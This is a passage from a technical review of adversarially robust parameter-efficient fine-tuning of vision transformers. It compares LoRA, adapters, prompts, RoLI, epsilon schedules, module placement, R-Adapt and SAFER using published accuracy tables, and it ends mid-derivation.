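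Some of the ViT-B reversal probably comes from a weak baseline. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, started from robust ViT-B and Swin-B models in the same public collection and also trained with PGD-7 at 8/255. Their full fine-tuning of the ViT-B reached 59.42% on CIFAR-10 and 46.15% on Caltech256, about eight and nine points higher than Hua and colleagues reported. They report the best test result from any point in training, which inflates every method's score. Even so, their CIFAR-10 result for bias tuning was slightly lower than Hua and colleagues' result, so this reporting choice alone doesn't explain the gap.

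With the stronger baseline, the best method depends on the dataset. These are the robust accuracies that Zhao and Bagchi measured under PGD-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| Dataset | ViT-B, all weights | ViT-B, adapters | ViT-B, biases | Swin-B, all weights | Swin-B, adapters | Swin-B, biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 46.15 | 52.60 | 51.99 | 50.24 | 57.78 | 57.42 |
| Stanford Dogs | 20.85 | 26.67 | 28.28 | 24.48 | 36.77 | 37.18 |
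| Oxford Flowers | 49.83 | 46.82 | 46.14 | 48.43 | 49.85 | 49.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.42 | 58.22 | 51.35 | 60.08 | 58.88 | 52.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.67 | 36.29 | 33.14 | 36.17 | 36.90 | 35.28 |

With a robust backbone, small modules clearly beat full fine-tuning on Caltech256 and Stanford Dogs, whose photographs resemble those in ImageNet. Full fine-tuning does better on CIFAR-10, which has tiny images and a large training set.

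### What the backbone contributes

Hua and colleagues measured how much robustness a model inherits from pretraining by fine-tuning the robust backbones on clean images only and then attacking the resulting models. On Caltech256, a Swin-B kept 47.10% robust accuracy when only its head was trained, 11.50% with deep prompts, and 0.16% with full fine-tuning. Adversarial training then added about seven points to the head-only model, bringing it to 54.47%, but accounted for nearly all of the fully fine-tuned model's 49.13%.

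Linear probing trains only the head, so it preserves the backbone's robust features but can't adapt them to a task that needs different ones. On CIFAR-10, it trails every other method by about 16 points or more. Its performance also depends on the perturbation budget used in pretraining. Under AutoAttack on Stanford Dogs, the head-only Swin-B scored 73.5% at 4/255, more than any other method that started with a random head. At 8/255, it fell to 30.9%, below all four small modules.

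Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained a ViT-B on ImageNet with two interchangeable classification tokens of 768 numbers each. With the clean token, the model scored 83.56% on clean images and 0.01% under PGD-40 at 4/255. With the adversarial token, it scored 77.69% and 49.87%. The two modes shared all other weights, but because those weights were trained with both tokens, the result may not show that a standard ViT needs very little to become robust.

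In this version of the ViT, the head's input is the average of the final patch tokens, excluding the classification token. The classification token can therefore affect the prediction only through attention, much like a single shallow prompt.

But this was not fine-tuning of a frozen network. Rebuffi and colleagues trained the whole model from scratch for 300 epochs on the loss

$$\alpha L\big(f(x;\psi\cup\phi_{\text{clean}}),y\big) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\psi\cup\phi_{\text{adv}}),y\big)$$

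where $\phi_{\text{clean}}$ and $\phi_{\text{adv}}$ are the two tokens, $\psi$ is everything else and $\alpha$ sets the weight of clean images. The second term contains $\psi$ as well as the adversarial token. Every training step therefore updated the 86 million shared weights on adversarial images, and the shared layers learned to compute robust features whenever the adversarial token was present. Swapping the token selects a behaviour that is already in the weights.

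The separate tokens were still necessary. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained on the same mixture of clean and adversarial images without them, the model reached 82.37% on clean images and 0% under attack. The number of separate parameters made little difference to robust accuracy. Giving each mode its own normalisation parameters added 38,000 parameters and produced 50.02% robust accuracy, while giving each its own patch embedding added 591,000 and produced 50.69%.

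Because the two modes share their other weights, they can also be blended by mixing their tokens, which trades clean accuracy smoothly against robustness. Rebuffi and colleagues tried the same blending with all the weights of two separate networks, one given standard training and the other adversarial training. Mixing in only 10% of the standard network cut the adversarial network's robust accuracy from 56.19% to 8.56% and its clean accuracy from 76.88% to 28.72%.

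Rebuffi and colleagues did not adversarially train a token on a frozen standard ViT, which would have been the direct test. The nearest evidence comes from Hua and colleagues, whose deep prompts gave a standard ViT-B 31.40% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.89% on Caltech256, using 92,160 parameters, 120 times as many as one token. The two studies used different datasets and budgets, so their numbers are not directly comparable. They suggest that prompts can add some robustness to a standard backbone, but much less than they can get from a backbone that is already robust.

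Even the jointly trained model, using its adversarial token, was less robust than the same ViT-B after ordinary adversarial training, scoring 49.87% against 56.19%. Giving adversarial images more weight, by lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.4, raised the token's score to 52.19%. Under a stronger set of attacks that included AutoAttack, the token scored 49.55% with $\alpha = 0.4$, and the ordinary adversarially trained model scored 54.15%.

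### Raising epsilon gradually

Hua and colleagues concluded that small modules need a robust backbone. However, in all their runs from standard backbones, they used attacks at the full 8/255 from the first step, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that starting at full strength itself harms training. In full fine-tuning at a fixed 4/255, validation accuracy on clean images stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, until about epoch 25 on Stanford Cars, and for more than 30 of the 50 epochs on FGVC-Aircraft. The longer this delay, the worse the final model was. Without attacks, the models began learning in the first epoch.

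Their remedy is to start with clean images and raise epsilon in a straight line:

$$\epsilon(t) = \epsilon_{\text{target}}\cdot\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right)$$

Here $t$ is the epoch, and they set $T_1 = 12$ and $T_2 = 37$. The model first learns the task on clean images, then trains against gradually stronger attacks, and spends the last 13 epochs at the full budget. When they trained a Swin-B on Stanford Cars, its final clean accuracy was only 1.3% if the budget jumped from zero to 8/255 at epoch 12, compared with 78.0% if it rose gradually.

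With the epsilon schedule, CLIP becomes a more robust backbone than a ViT with ordinary ImageNet pretraining. At 8/255 on Caltech256, the schedule raised the robust accuracy of a fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B from 7.29% to 33.70% under ten-step APGD, and that of an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B from 19.52% to 26.89%. Across all five datasets, the scheduled CLIP model averaged 24.94% and the scheduled ImageNet model 11.63%. CLIP's failure under a fixed epsilon is therefore due more to the training than to the pretrained features.

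The ordinary ImageNet ViT-B gained mainly in clean accuracy, which rose from 44.95% to 72.86% on Caltech256. Its robust accuracy of 26.89% is only about a point above the 25.91% that Hua and colleagues got with a fixed epsilon, and the two results used different pretrained weights and slightly different attacks.

Robust backbones usually still do better. At 4/255, a robust ViT-B with a fixed epsilon reached 57.73% on Caltech256 and 43.30% on FGVC-Aircraft, compared with 46.64% and 33.90% for the scheduled CLIP model. But the CLIP model did better on Stanford Cars, with 58.60% against 49.30%. A plausible reason is that CLIP's two billion web training images include far more labelled car photographs than ImageNet does.

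*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) supports a similar division. It compared 40 pretrained backbones, each with two adversarial losses, on six small datasets, with all training attacks at 4/255. Robust backbones took the top three places when only the head was trained, and again after five epochs of full fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best configuration with a robust backbone came ninth of 80. The winner was a convolutional network with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. The ranking combines performance on clean images, under three kinds of adversarial attack, and on images with common defects such as blur, so the ninth-place configuration may rank differently on robustness to pixel-limited attacks alone.

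Neither study tested LoRA, adapters or prompts, and Ngnawé and colleagues list LoRA with a rising epsilon as an open question. The schedule might well prevent collapses like LoRA's 1% on Caltech256, since the module would first learn the task on clean images. It can't help linear probing much, because the frozen features stay fragile however weak the first attacks are. A robust backbone is still the safer choice for a user who has to keep it frozen.

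### Starting from a trained head

A new classification head with random weights can't yet separate the classes. Because gradients reach the modules, or the backbone in full fine-tuning, through this head, early updates can distort robust features before the head has learned to use them.

Hua and colleagues proposed robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which has two training stages. The first is linear probing, which trains only the head on adversarial images while the robust backbone stays frozen. The second starts from that head and runs adversarial fine-tuning on either the small modules or all weights. New adapters and LoRA modules initially have no effect on the output, so the second stage begins with the robustness that linear probing preserved. Hua and colleagues left out prompts because even all-zero prompts change the output.

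They tested RoLI on a robust Swin-B with five datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Caltech256, Stanford Dogs and CUB200, a set of 200 bird species. The table gives mean robust accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, in per cent:

| What is trained in the second stage | Random head | RoLI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 40.04 | 46.25 | 6.21 |
| Adapters | 42.43 | 43.34 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 42.17 | 44.37 | 2.20 |
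| Biases | 43.74 | 44.20 | 0.46 |

The average gain was 2.44 points, and clean accuracy rose by 3.88 points. The caption of their results table swaps these two numbers. Full fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement and, with RoLI, overtook all the small modules. The average gain under AutoAttack was 3.53 points, at 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

Much of this gain comes from Stanford Dogs, where RoLI raised full fine-tuning from 24.79% to 45.57%, two thirds of that method's total gain. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet photographs, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has already been trained on these breeds, and a trained head can use what the backbone learned. On CUB200, however, RoLI lowered the robust accuracy of adapters, LoRA and bias tuning by between 1.5 and 4.2 points.

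In some cases the second stage also added almost nothing to linear probing. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing alone reached 45.45%, and its AutoAttack scores exactly match those of RoLI with full fine-tuning at both budgets. On Caltech256, the three parameter-efficient methods with RoLI all finished within 0.2 points of linear probing's 54.47%. There, RoLI mainly kept the later training from degrading a good head. On CIFAR-10 the second stage helped much more, taking LoRA from linear probing's 37.30% to 58.62%.

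Zhao and Bagchi repeated the Stanford Dogs test with full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B. RoLI again raised robust accuracy at 8/255, from 24.48% to 36.56%, but bias tuning with a random head had reached 37.18%. At 4/255, RoLI raised full fine-tuning from 39.28% to 64.64%, short of the 68.96% from linear probing alone.

Hua and colleagues predict when linear probing will do well by comparing the clean accuracy of two runs on clean images, one that trains only the head and one that trains the whole network. This preliminary check takes little compute because neither run needs attacks. The relative difference in clean accuracy correlated at 0.896 with the relative difference in robust accuracy after adversarial training. However, they computed this by pairing runs from 51 models on only five datasets, so many of the points share a model and the correlation is less certain than it looks.

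RoLI is slow because it runs adversarial training twice. On Stanford Dogs, Zhao and Bagchi needed 749 minutes for the two stages with PGD-7. Replacing PGD with one-step FGSM attacks in both stages cut this to 182 minutes and lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 by 1.2 points.

An ordinary linear probe trained on clean images can also supply the starting head. In Hua and colleagues' tests of full fine-tuning on Caltech256, robust accuracy was 52.85% with this head, 49.13% with a random head and 55.42% with RoLI. On CIFAR-10, the linear probe was hardly better than a random head (59.34% against 59.12%), while RoLI reached 60.85%.

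## Where to place the modules

Placing a module means choosing which component to modify (the patch embedding, the attention or MLP layers, the normalisations or the classification head) and which of the twelve blocks to modify it in. These choices are easy to confuse because the patch embedding is both a component and the earliest point in the network. The evidence on components is fairly direct, but the evidence on depth is much weaker than some published claims suggest.

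### Components

Yuan and colleagues put LoRA modules on the attention and MLP layers of every block, then added modules to the classification head, the patch embedding, or both. They tested a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10, with attacks at 8/255:

| Where the LoRA modules sit | Trainable parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP | 4.72 | 84.11 | 49.96 | 45.13 |
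| Attention, MLP and head | 4.74 | 84.36 | 50.31 | 45.59 |
| Attention, MLP and patch embedding | 4.74 | 84.21 | 50.49 | 45.67 |
| All four | 4.77 | 85.55 | 50.83 | 46.26 |

Each addition raises accuracy under AutoAttack by about half a point, or roughly 50 of the 10,000 test images, and together they raise it by about one point. Yuan and colleagues report repeated runs only for the complete FullLoRA set-up, whose accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 0.09 points over five runs. If the partial versions vary as little, a half-point gain is larger than training noise.

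The additions also have few parameters. The parameter counts are consistent with patches of 4 × 4 pixels, for which the whole patch embedding has 37,632 parameters. A rank-32 module on it has 26,112, so training the whole embedding instead would add only 11,520 trainable parameters.

The half-point gain for the head comes from adapting it instead of leaving it frozen. The parameter totals show this, because going from ten classes to a hundred adds 0.07 million parameters to full fine-tuning, the size of the larger head, but adds none to the LoRA count. Most other studies train the head fully, so their results already include this gain.

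Training only the patch embedding or only the normalisation layers gives low accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training the patch embedding gave 41.14% clean accuracy and 15.13% under AutoAttack, while training the normalisation layers gave 35.64% and 20.97%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy under AutoAttack was 24.80% for the patch embedding and 27.60% for the normalisation layers, compared with 60.00% for LoRA. The head also seems to have been frozen in these runs, which may explain part of the low clean accuracy. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because LoRA reached 84.11% with a head that also appears to have been frozen.

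For prompts, the patch embedding matters far more. Eskandar and colleagues trained a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with and without it, using a loss that combines clean and adversarial images. They trained the head in every case:

| What is trained besides the head | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow prompts | 19,000 | 44.72 | 15.24 |
| Deep prompts | 230,000 | 67.45 | 26.75 |
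| Shallow prompts and patch embedding | 600,000 | 67.80 | 29.44 |
| Deep prompts and patch embedding | 820,000 | 79.05 | 38.27 |

Training the patch embedding along with the prompts raised robust accuracy by 11.5 points for deep prompts and 14.2 points for shallow prompts. Shallow prompts with a trained embedding did slightly better than deep prompts without one.

Eskandar and colleagues point out that prompts enter after the patch embedding and can't change how it maps the image. If an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to one patch, that patch's token shifts by $\delta E$, where $E$ is the embedding matrix, whatever the prompts are. Training $E$ can reduce this shift for the patterns that attacks tend to use. Since $E$ is linear, this also weakens the same patterns in the image itself, so the network loses some real detail. Shrinking $E$ uniformly would achieve little, because the layer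 normalisation in each block would largely undo it.

LoRA needs this help less. A LoRA module on the first block's query, key and value matrices already changes how that block projects the patch tokens, so it can learn to suppress some of the directions in which $\delta E$ is large. It can't remove $\delta E$ from the tokens themselves, which continue through the skip connection, but modules in later blocks can adjust those blocks' projections in the same way. Prompts leave all these matrices unchanged. This difference would explain why the same component adds half a point in one study and more than eleven in the other.

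Some of the gain with prompts may come from the number of parameters rather than their location. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the patch embedding has 590,592 parameters, which is 72% of the 820,000. Eskandar and colleagues didn't test the same number of parameters elsewhere, for example in longer deep prompts, so their test can't separate the two effects. They also compared the four versions only under PGD-10. The best version's accuracy fell from 38.27% under PGD-10 to 19.90% under AutoAttack, and it is unknown how much of the 11.5-point gain would remain under the stronger attack.

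Neither study separates the effect of adapting attention layers from that of adapting MLP layers. Yuan and colleagues adapted both from the start. Hua and colleagues adapted only queries and values and came within three points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, so attention alone may be enough for much of the effect, but the two studies used different training and attacks. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine Tuning* (2025) found that methods that modify attention layers balance accuracy and robustness better than those that modify only the outermost layers. This fits the poor results for the patch embedding alone, though the paper appears to concern ordinary fine-tuning.

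### Spreading prompts over the blocks

Deep prompts usually have more parameters than shallow ones, so a plain comparison doesn't show whether depth helps. Eskandar and colleagues removed this difference by fixing a pool of 96 tokens and dividing it equally among the first 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 blocks. They kept the patch embedding frozen, so every version trains the same number of parameters:

| Blocks with prompts | Tokens in each | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
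|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 27.33 | 18.34 |
| 1–2 | 48 | 32.74 | 21.07 |
| 1–4 | 24 | 40.03 | 24.83 |
| 1–6 | 16 | 40.78 | 25.49 |
| 1–8 | 12 | 41.14 | 25.68 |
| 1–12 | 8 | 40.24 | 25.17 |

Spreading the tokens over four blocks instead of one adds 6.5 points of robust accuracy, and using more than four makes little further difference. The half-point drop from eight blocks to twelve probably isn't meaningful, since Eskandar and colleagues elsewhere list two results for the same configuration that differ by a full point.

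Every version prompts block 1, and none prompts late blocks without early ones, so the flat part doesn't show that only the first four blocks matter. The experiment tests how widely to spread the tokens, but it doesn't test where a narrow group of them would work best.

A simpler explanation is that adding tokens to a single block has diminishing returns. An attention head in a ViT-B has only 64 dimensions, so the last 32 of 96 tokens in one block add no new directions to its output. Moving them to any other block, early or late, might have helped. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing the results of putting 24 tokens in each of blocks 1–4, each of blocks 5–8, and each of blocks 9–12.

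The low clean accuracy is another reason for caution. None of these models classifies even half of the unaltered images correctly, although there are only ten classes, and the pattern may change in models that have learned the task better. The shallow prompts in the earlier table also reached a clean accuracy of 44.72% with about 15 tokens, whereas 96 tokens in the first block reached only 27.33% here. The two experiments must differ in more than the number of tokens, so their results aren't directly comparable.

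### Replacing early layers in CLIP

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, make the strongest published case for early layers. They compared the image encoder of standard CLIP with those of FARE and TeCoA, two versions of CLIP made by full adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet at 4/255. CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of short captions, so it needs no trained head.

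Their main experiment replaces the parts of standard CLIP with those of a robust version, one after another from the input upwards, and attacks the hybrid after each replacement. On Caltech256 at 4/255, standard CLIP scored 0% under AutoAttack. Using FARE's patch embedding raised the score to 55.0%, and adding the attention module from FARE's first block raised it to 80.7%. The remaining layers added little. The pattern was the same with TeCoA's layers and on four other datasets.

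Nie and colleagues also found that FARE's patch embedding responds more strongly than standard CLIP's to low spatial frequencies, meaning broad shapes, and less strongly to fine patterns. FARE's first attention module produces almost the same output for every image. The average cosine similarity between its output for a plain white image and its outputs for 500 random images was 0.95, against 0.37 in standard CLIP. They suggest that the module attends to bright, empty regions because small perturbations hardly affect such regions.

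Replacing more of the later layers with FARE's lowered both clean and robust accuracy on Flowers102, a dataset of flower photographs that neither robust version was fine-tuned on. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since full fine-tuning had adapted those layers to ImageNet's classes. This is a drawback for CLIP, which people use on new categories without retraining. It matters less for someone who trains modules on the task they will be used for, because changes in the deep layers would then fit the right classes.

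On the strength of these findings, they built R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights frozen and adds two parts at the very beginning. A Gaussian filter smooths the image, and a fixed matrix $A$, called the anchor, largely replaces the output $h$ of the first attention module:

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

In the simplest version, $A$ is standard CLIP's response to a white image, and nothing is trained. The best version, R-Adapt⁺, trains only $A$, using 2,000 adversarial images, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Averaged over 16 datasets, it scored 67.0% on clean images and 57.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while FARE scored 56.2% and 52.8%.

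If those figures are right, adjusting one matrix near the input is better than retraining the entire encoder, but there are good reasons to doubt the figures.

### Did the attacks include the filter and the anchor?

A white-box attack on R-Adapt has to compute gradients through the filter and the anchor as well as CLIP. This would be easy because the filter is linear and the anchor is constant. Nie and colleagues don't state whether they did this, and in March 2026 the *R-Adapt* repository still listed the code as "coming soon".

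Several of their results are hard to explain if the attacks went through the whole model. The plainest is the effect of the filter alone. It multiplies each spatial frequency by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{D^2}{2D_0^2}\right), \qquad D_0 = 40$$

where $D$ is the frequency in cycles per image. On an image 224 pixels wide, this is the same as a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of about 0.9 pixels, which a viewer would barely notice. A pattern with 20 cycles across the image keeps 88% of its strength. An attacker who knows about the filter can simply use such coarser patterns at the full budget. Yet the filter alone raised standard CLIP's accuracy on Caltech256 at 4/255 from 0% to 57.5%. Without a filter, PGD had already cut CLIP's average accuracy to 1.6% at a quarter of that budget.

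A slight blur does work against perturbations computed for the unblurred model, because it removes the fine detail they contain a lot of. The 57.5% is what one would expect from such an attack.

The results for FARE and TeCoA are also suspicious, although these models contain no filter or anchor. TeCoA's average accuracy was 49.6% on clean images and, under PGD, 48.7% at 1/255, 48.6% at 2/255 and 48.4% at 4/255, so quadrupling the budget lowered it by only 0.3 points. By contrast, a ViT-B that Rebuffi and colleagues trained adversarially on ImageNet lost about 21 points at 4/255. TeCoA's small drop would make sense if the attacks had been computed on standard CLIP and then transferred to the other models.

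The training of the anchor follows the same pattern. The formula for R-Adapt⁺ minimises the loss over a small set of adversarial images and has no inner maximization, so it does not require new attacks as the anchor changes. For Qwen3-VL, another model they tested, Nie and colleagues state that they first generated 2,000 adversarial images against the vision encoder and then optimised the anchor on them. An anchor trained this way learns to undo attacks on the original encoder. Eskandar and colleagues showed that accuracy under attacks on the original model can be misleading. In their tests, prompts trained against attacks on the bare backbone kept 87.62% accuracy under such attacks but only 1.15% under attacks that accounted for the prompts.

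All of this evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the R-Adapt attacks left out the inserted parts. Until someone runs AutoAttack through the complete model, the 57.2% should count as accuracy under an unspecified attack.

The same doubt applies to the replacement experiment. If the attacker computed the perturbations on standard CLIP, the 55.0% and 80.7% measure how well each hybrid withstands perturbations made for another model. FARE's patch embedding, which favours low frequencies, would then help for much the same reason as the blur, and the two do give nearly the same accuracy (55.0% with the patch embedding, 57.5% with the blur). The doubt doesn't affect the measurements of what the early layers have learned, because those don't depend on any attack. Full adversarial fine-tuning therefore still appears to change CLIP's first layers a great deal, but how much of the final robustness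 comes from those layers is unknown.

### Selecting layers by sharpness

One could also let the model determine the placement. Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, rank the layers of a vision transformer by how sensitive the adversarial loss is to small changes in each layer's weights, and then train only the most sensitive ones. For layer $i$ with weights $w_i$ and a batch of images $x$, they define the sharpness as

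$$\gamma_i = \sum_x \Big[\max_{\|v\|_2 \le \rho} L_{\text{adv}}(w_i + v, x) - L_{\text{adv}}(w_i, x)\Big] \approx \rho \sum_x \left\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial w_i}\right\|_2$$

The approximation treats the loss as linear near the current weights, so in practice it ranks layers by the length of their gradients. One backward pass on 50 images is enough to compute the ranking. The idea is that a sharp layer sits in a narrow minimum of the loss and has probably overfitted to the training attacks.

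Gopal and colleagues first train the whole network with ordinary adversarial training. They then freeze everything except the sharpest layers, about 5% of the total, and train these with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is designed to find weights where nearby values also give a low loss. They recompute the ranking every ten epochs.

To check whether the ranking matters, they also ran the procedure with randomly chosen layers. These are the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. DeiT-Tiny is a very small ViT, and ViT-S is smaller than ViT-B:

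| Model | Layers trained | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | All, with SAM | 77.12 | 54.45 | 45.12 |
| DeiT-Tiny | Random | 79.15 | 65.46 | 45.38 |
| DeiT-Tiny | Sharpest | 82.36 | 68.50 | 50.12 |
| ViT-S | All, with SAM | 80.11 | 52.10 | 48.11 |
| ViT-S | Random | 80.19 | 64.35 | 46.19 |
| ViT-S | Sharpest | 83.40 | 68.89 | 50.12 |

Under AutoAttack, training the sharpest layers scores four to five points higher than training random ones, which on average does no better than training every layer. The gain over training every layer is far larger under PGD-20, but most of it also appears with random layers and so depends little on the choice of layers.

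The gap between the two attacks is a reason for caution about these results. For the sharpest layers in DeiT-Tiny, accuracy is 68.50% under PGD-20 and 50.12% under AutoAttack, a difference of 18 points. The difference was nine points when Gopal and colleagues trained all layers with SAM. Raising the number of PGD steps to 100 hardly changed the result, so something other than too few steps was weakening the attack. Their tables also contain a few results that shouldn't be possible, such as a SAM-trained model on CIFAR-10 with 38.65% accuracy under PGD-20 but 45.02% under AutoAttack, which should be the harder test.

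This affects the LoRA results most, because Gopal and colleagues report those only for PGD-20. On a ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| Training of the LoRA modules | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 75.50 | 60.70 |
| With SAM | 78.80 | 65.10 |
| SAFER | 81.40 | 70.20 |

DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the length and direction of the weight vectors separately, scored about one point higher. SAFER improves on ordinary adversarial training by 9.5 points, but if AutoAttack lowered the score of this model as much as that of the fully trained version, little of that lead might remain. Even the first row looks too high, since it is almost eight points above the result that Gopal and colleagues list for adversarial training of all the ViT-B's weights, and almost eleven above the 49.96% that Yuan and colleagues measured for LoRA under PGD-20.

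Choosing the sharpest layers would put the modules in different places from those R-Adapt suggests. For DeiT-Tiny, the supplement to *SAFER* lists layers 11, 10, 13, 8 and 16 as the sharpest of 36 candidates. There are three candidates per block, so if the numbers run from the input upwards, layers 10 and 11 belong to the fourth block. ViT-S has the same number of blocks, but its list is 5, 9, 14, 20 and 25, which on the same numbering runs from the second block to the ninth. The lists are nearly identical for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but change from model to model, so a list from one backbone can't be applied to another.

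The ranking also depends on how the weights are scaled, which has no bearing on robustness. Doubling an attention head's value matrix and halving the matrix that mixes its output leaves the network's function unchanged. But it halves the gradient for the value matrix and doubles the gradient for the mixing matrix, so the two layers can swap places in the ranking.

SAFER has a more practical drawback for anyone with a frozen backbone, because it ranks the layers of a network that has already been adversarially trained. Gopal and colleagues found that training only selected layers from the beginning converged much more slowly. The selection also has to change during training, since keeping the initial choice lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2.6 points on DeiT-Tiny and 3.9 on ViT-S. With LoRA, every layer ever selected needs its own module, so the storage saving shrinks as new layers are selected.

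Layer selection can also reduce robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* describes an earlier method that picks critical layers by their features. When Gopal and colleagues applied it to DeiT-Tiny, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 48.10% to 46.29%.

### Transplanted layers and trained modules

Even if a fair attack confirmed the replacement experiment's finding that FARE's robustness comes mostly from its first layers, a small module in the first layers of a frozen network might not be able to learn what those layers learned.

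The transplanted layers came from full adversarial fine-tuning, in which all the later layers were trained along with them. The transplant shows that good early weights exist, but not that training can reach them from standard weights with the rest of the network frozen. They may be hard to find when the later layers stay fixed.

The small size of LoRA modules is another obstacle. In a ViT-B, the patch embedding and the first block's attention matrices hold about 3 million weights, and full fine-tuning can change them freely. A rank-32 LoRA module on the same five matrices would have about 0.25 million parameters. The change that makes FARE's first layers robust could have a high rank, but nobody has measured its rank.

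Yuan and colleagues came closest to testing directly whether robustness can be learned at the input of the network, in a run that trained only the patch embedding. It reached 15.13% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.13% for LoRA throughout the blocks. It was also far below the 55.0% that Nie and colleagues got by transplanting an embedding, although the comparison with CLIP isn't exact, since the dataset, backbone and budget all differ and the head was probably frozen. The prompt experiment also suggests that placing the trained parameters only at the start of the network works less well, because 96 tokens in the first block did worse than the same number spread over four blocks.

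The order of replacement matters too. Nie and colleagues always worked upwards from the input, so later layers only had to deal with whatever the early layers had not already stopped. Had they started from the output, the last layers might have looked important as well. Replacing one block at a time and leaving the others standard would have measured each block's effect separately.

There is a good argument for early placement independent of these experiments. A perturbation enters as a small change in the pixels, and in an undefended network each block can amplify it. An early module can weaken it before that happens and also affects the input of every later block. A module in block 11 has to repair features that ten frozen blocks have already distorted. But late features separate the classes better, which may make it easier for a late module to infer what the image should look like. Gao,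 Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, found that the advantage of fine-tuned models showed up in the middle to late layers, but they trained on blur and noise instead of adversarial attacks. They also measured where the correct class becomes readable, which can be well after the layer where a changed weight made the difference.

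### Choosing a placement

The evidence best supports putting modules in many blocks. Placing prompts in four blocks instead of one gave a clear gain for the same number of parameters, and increasing to twelve did not measurably hurt results. Nobody has run the equivalent test for LoRA and adapters, but the successful set-ups of Yuan and colleagues and of Hua and colleagues adapt every block, so there is no evidence that leaving some out is safe.

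Training the patch embedding is probably the next best option on a standard backbone. With prompts, it should come before adding more tokens, because the gain is large, although it has been measured only under PGD-10. With LoRA, the gain is about half a point under AutoAttack. At 4 × 4 pixels per patch, the extra parameters are negligible. At 16 × 16, the full embedding adds 0.59 million parameters per task, or about 2.4 megabytes, and a rank-32 module on it adds a twelfth of that. On a robust backbone, the embedding has presumably already learned to suppress the patterns that attacks use, so there is less reason to train it, but none of these ablations tested that case.

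The head should be trainable in any case. For LoRA, the safest choice within a block is to adapt both the attention and MLP layers, as Yuan and colleagues did, because no ablation shows how much dropping the MLP modules would reduce robustness.

Choosing layers by sharpness makes sense only for someone who has the compute to train the whole network adversarially first and will then check the result with AutoAttack. The benefit of placing modules only in the first layers is still a hypothesis. Training LoRA modules of the same rank in blocks 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12 of the same backbone, then running AutoAttack through each complete model, could test it with fairly little compute.

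## How many parameters, and low-rank or sparse

Even with LoRA modules in every block, Yuan and colleagues reached 45.13% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about three points below full adversarial fine-tuning. The modules may have too few parameters, which a higher rank would fix. Or they may have enough, but a low-rank product may be the wrong form for the weight change that robustness needs, in which case a different method is needed.

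### Raising the rank

Yuan and colleagues varied the rank of FullLoRA, their extended version of LoRA, on a standard ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| Method | Trainable parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FullLoRA, rank 8 | 1.27 | 84.52 | 49.26 | 45.10 |
| FullLoRA, rank 16 | 2.46 | 85.93 | 50.33 | 45.82 |
| FullLoRA, rank 32 | 4.85 | 87.12 | 51.38 | 46.94 |
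| FullLoRA, rank 64 | 9.62 | 86.82 | 51.50 | 47.12 |
| Plain LoRA, rank 32 | 4.72 | 84.11 | 49.96 | 45.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.15 | 82.83 | 52.85 | 48.26 |

Going from rank 8 to rank 32 adds 1.84 points under AutoAttack. Going from rank 32 to rank 64 adds only 0.18 points and 4.77 million parameters. Repeated runs at rank 32 had a standard deviation of 0.09 points, so the last gain is barely larger than the noise.

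The small gain from that last doubling suggests that a shortage of parameters is not the main problem. Another 3.6 doublings would take the rank to 768, at which point it no longer constrains a 768 × 768 matrix. At 0.18 points each, they would bring FullLoRA to about 47.8%, still half a point short of full fine-tuning. This extrapolates from one small step, but it suggests that part of the gap has another cause, such as the weights FullLoRA leaves frozen or how its modules are trained.

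FullLoRA at rank 8 is as robust as plain LoRA at rank 32 but has about a quarter of the parameters, so a module's design and placement matter at least as much as its size.

The sweep has a weakness, though, because changing the rank also changes how fast the module trains. LoRA's matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the first training step changes only $B$. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the product $BA$ then changes by

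$$\Delta(BA) = -\eta\, G A^\top A, \qquad \mathbb{E}[A^\top A] = r\sigma^2 I$$

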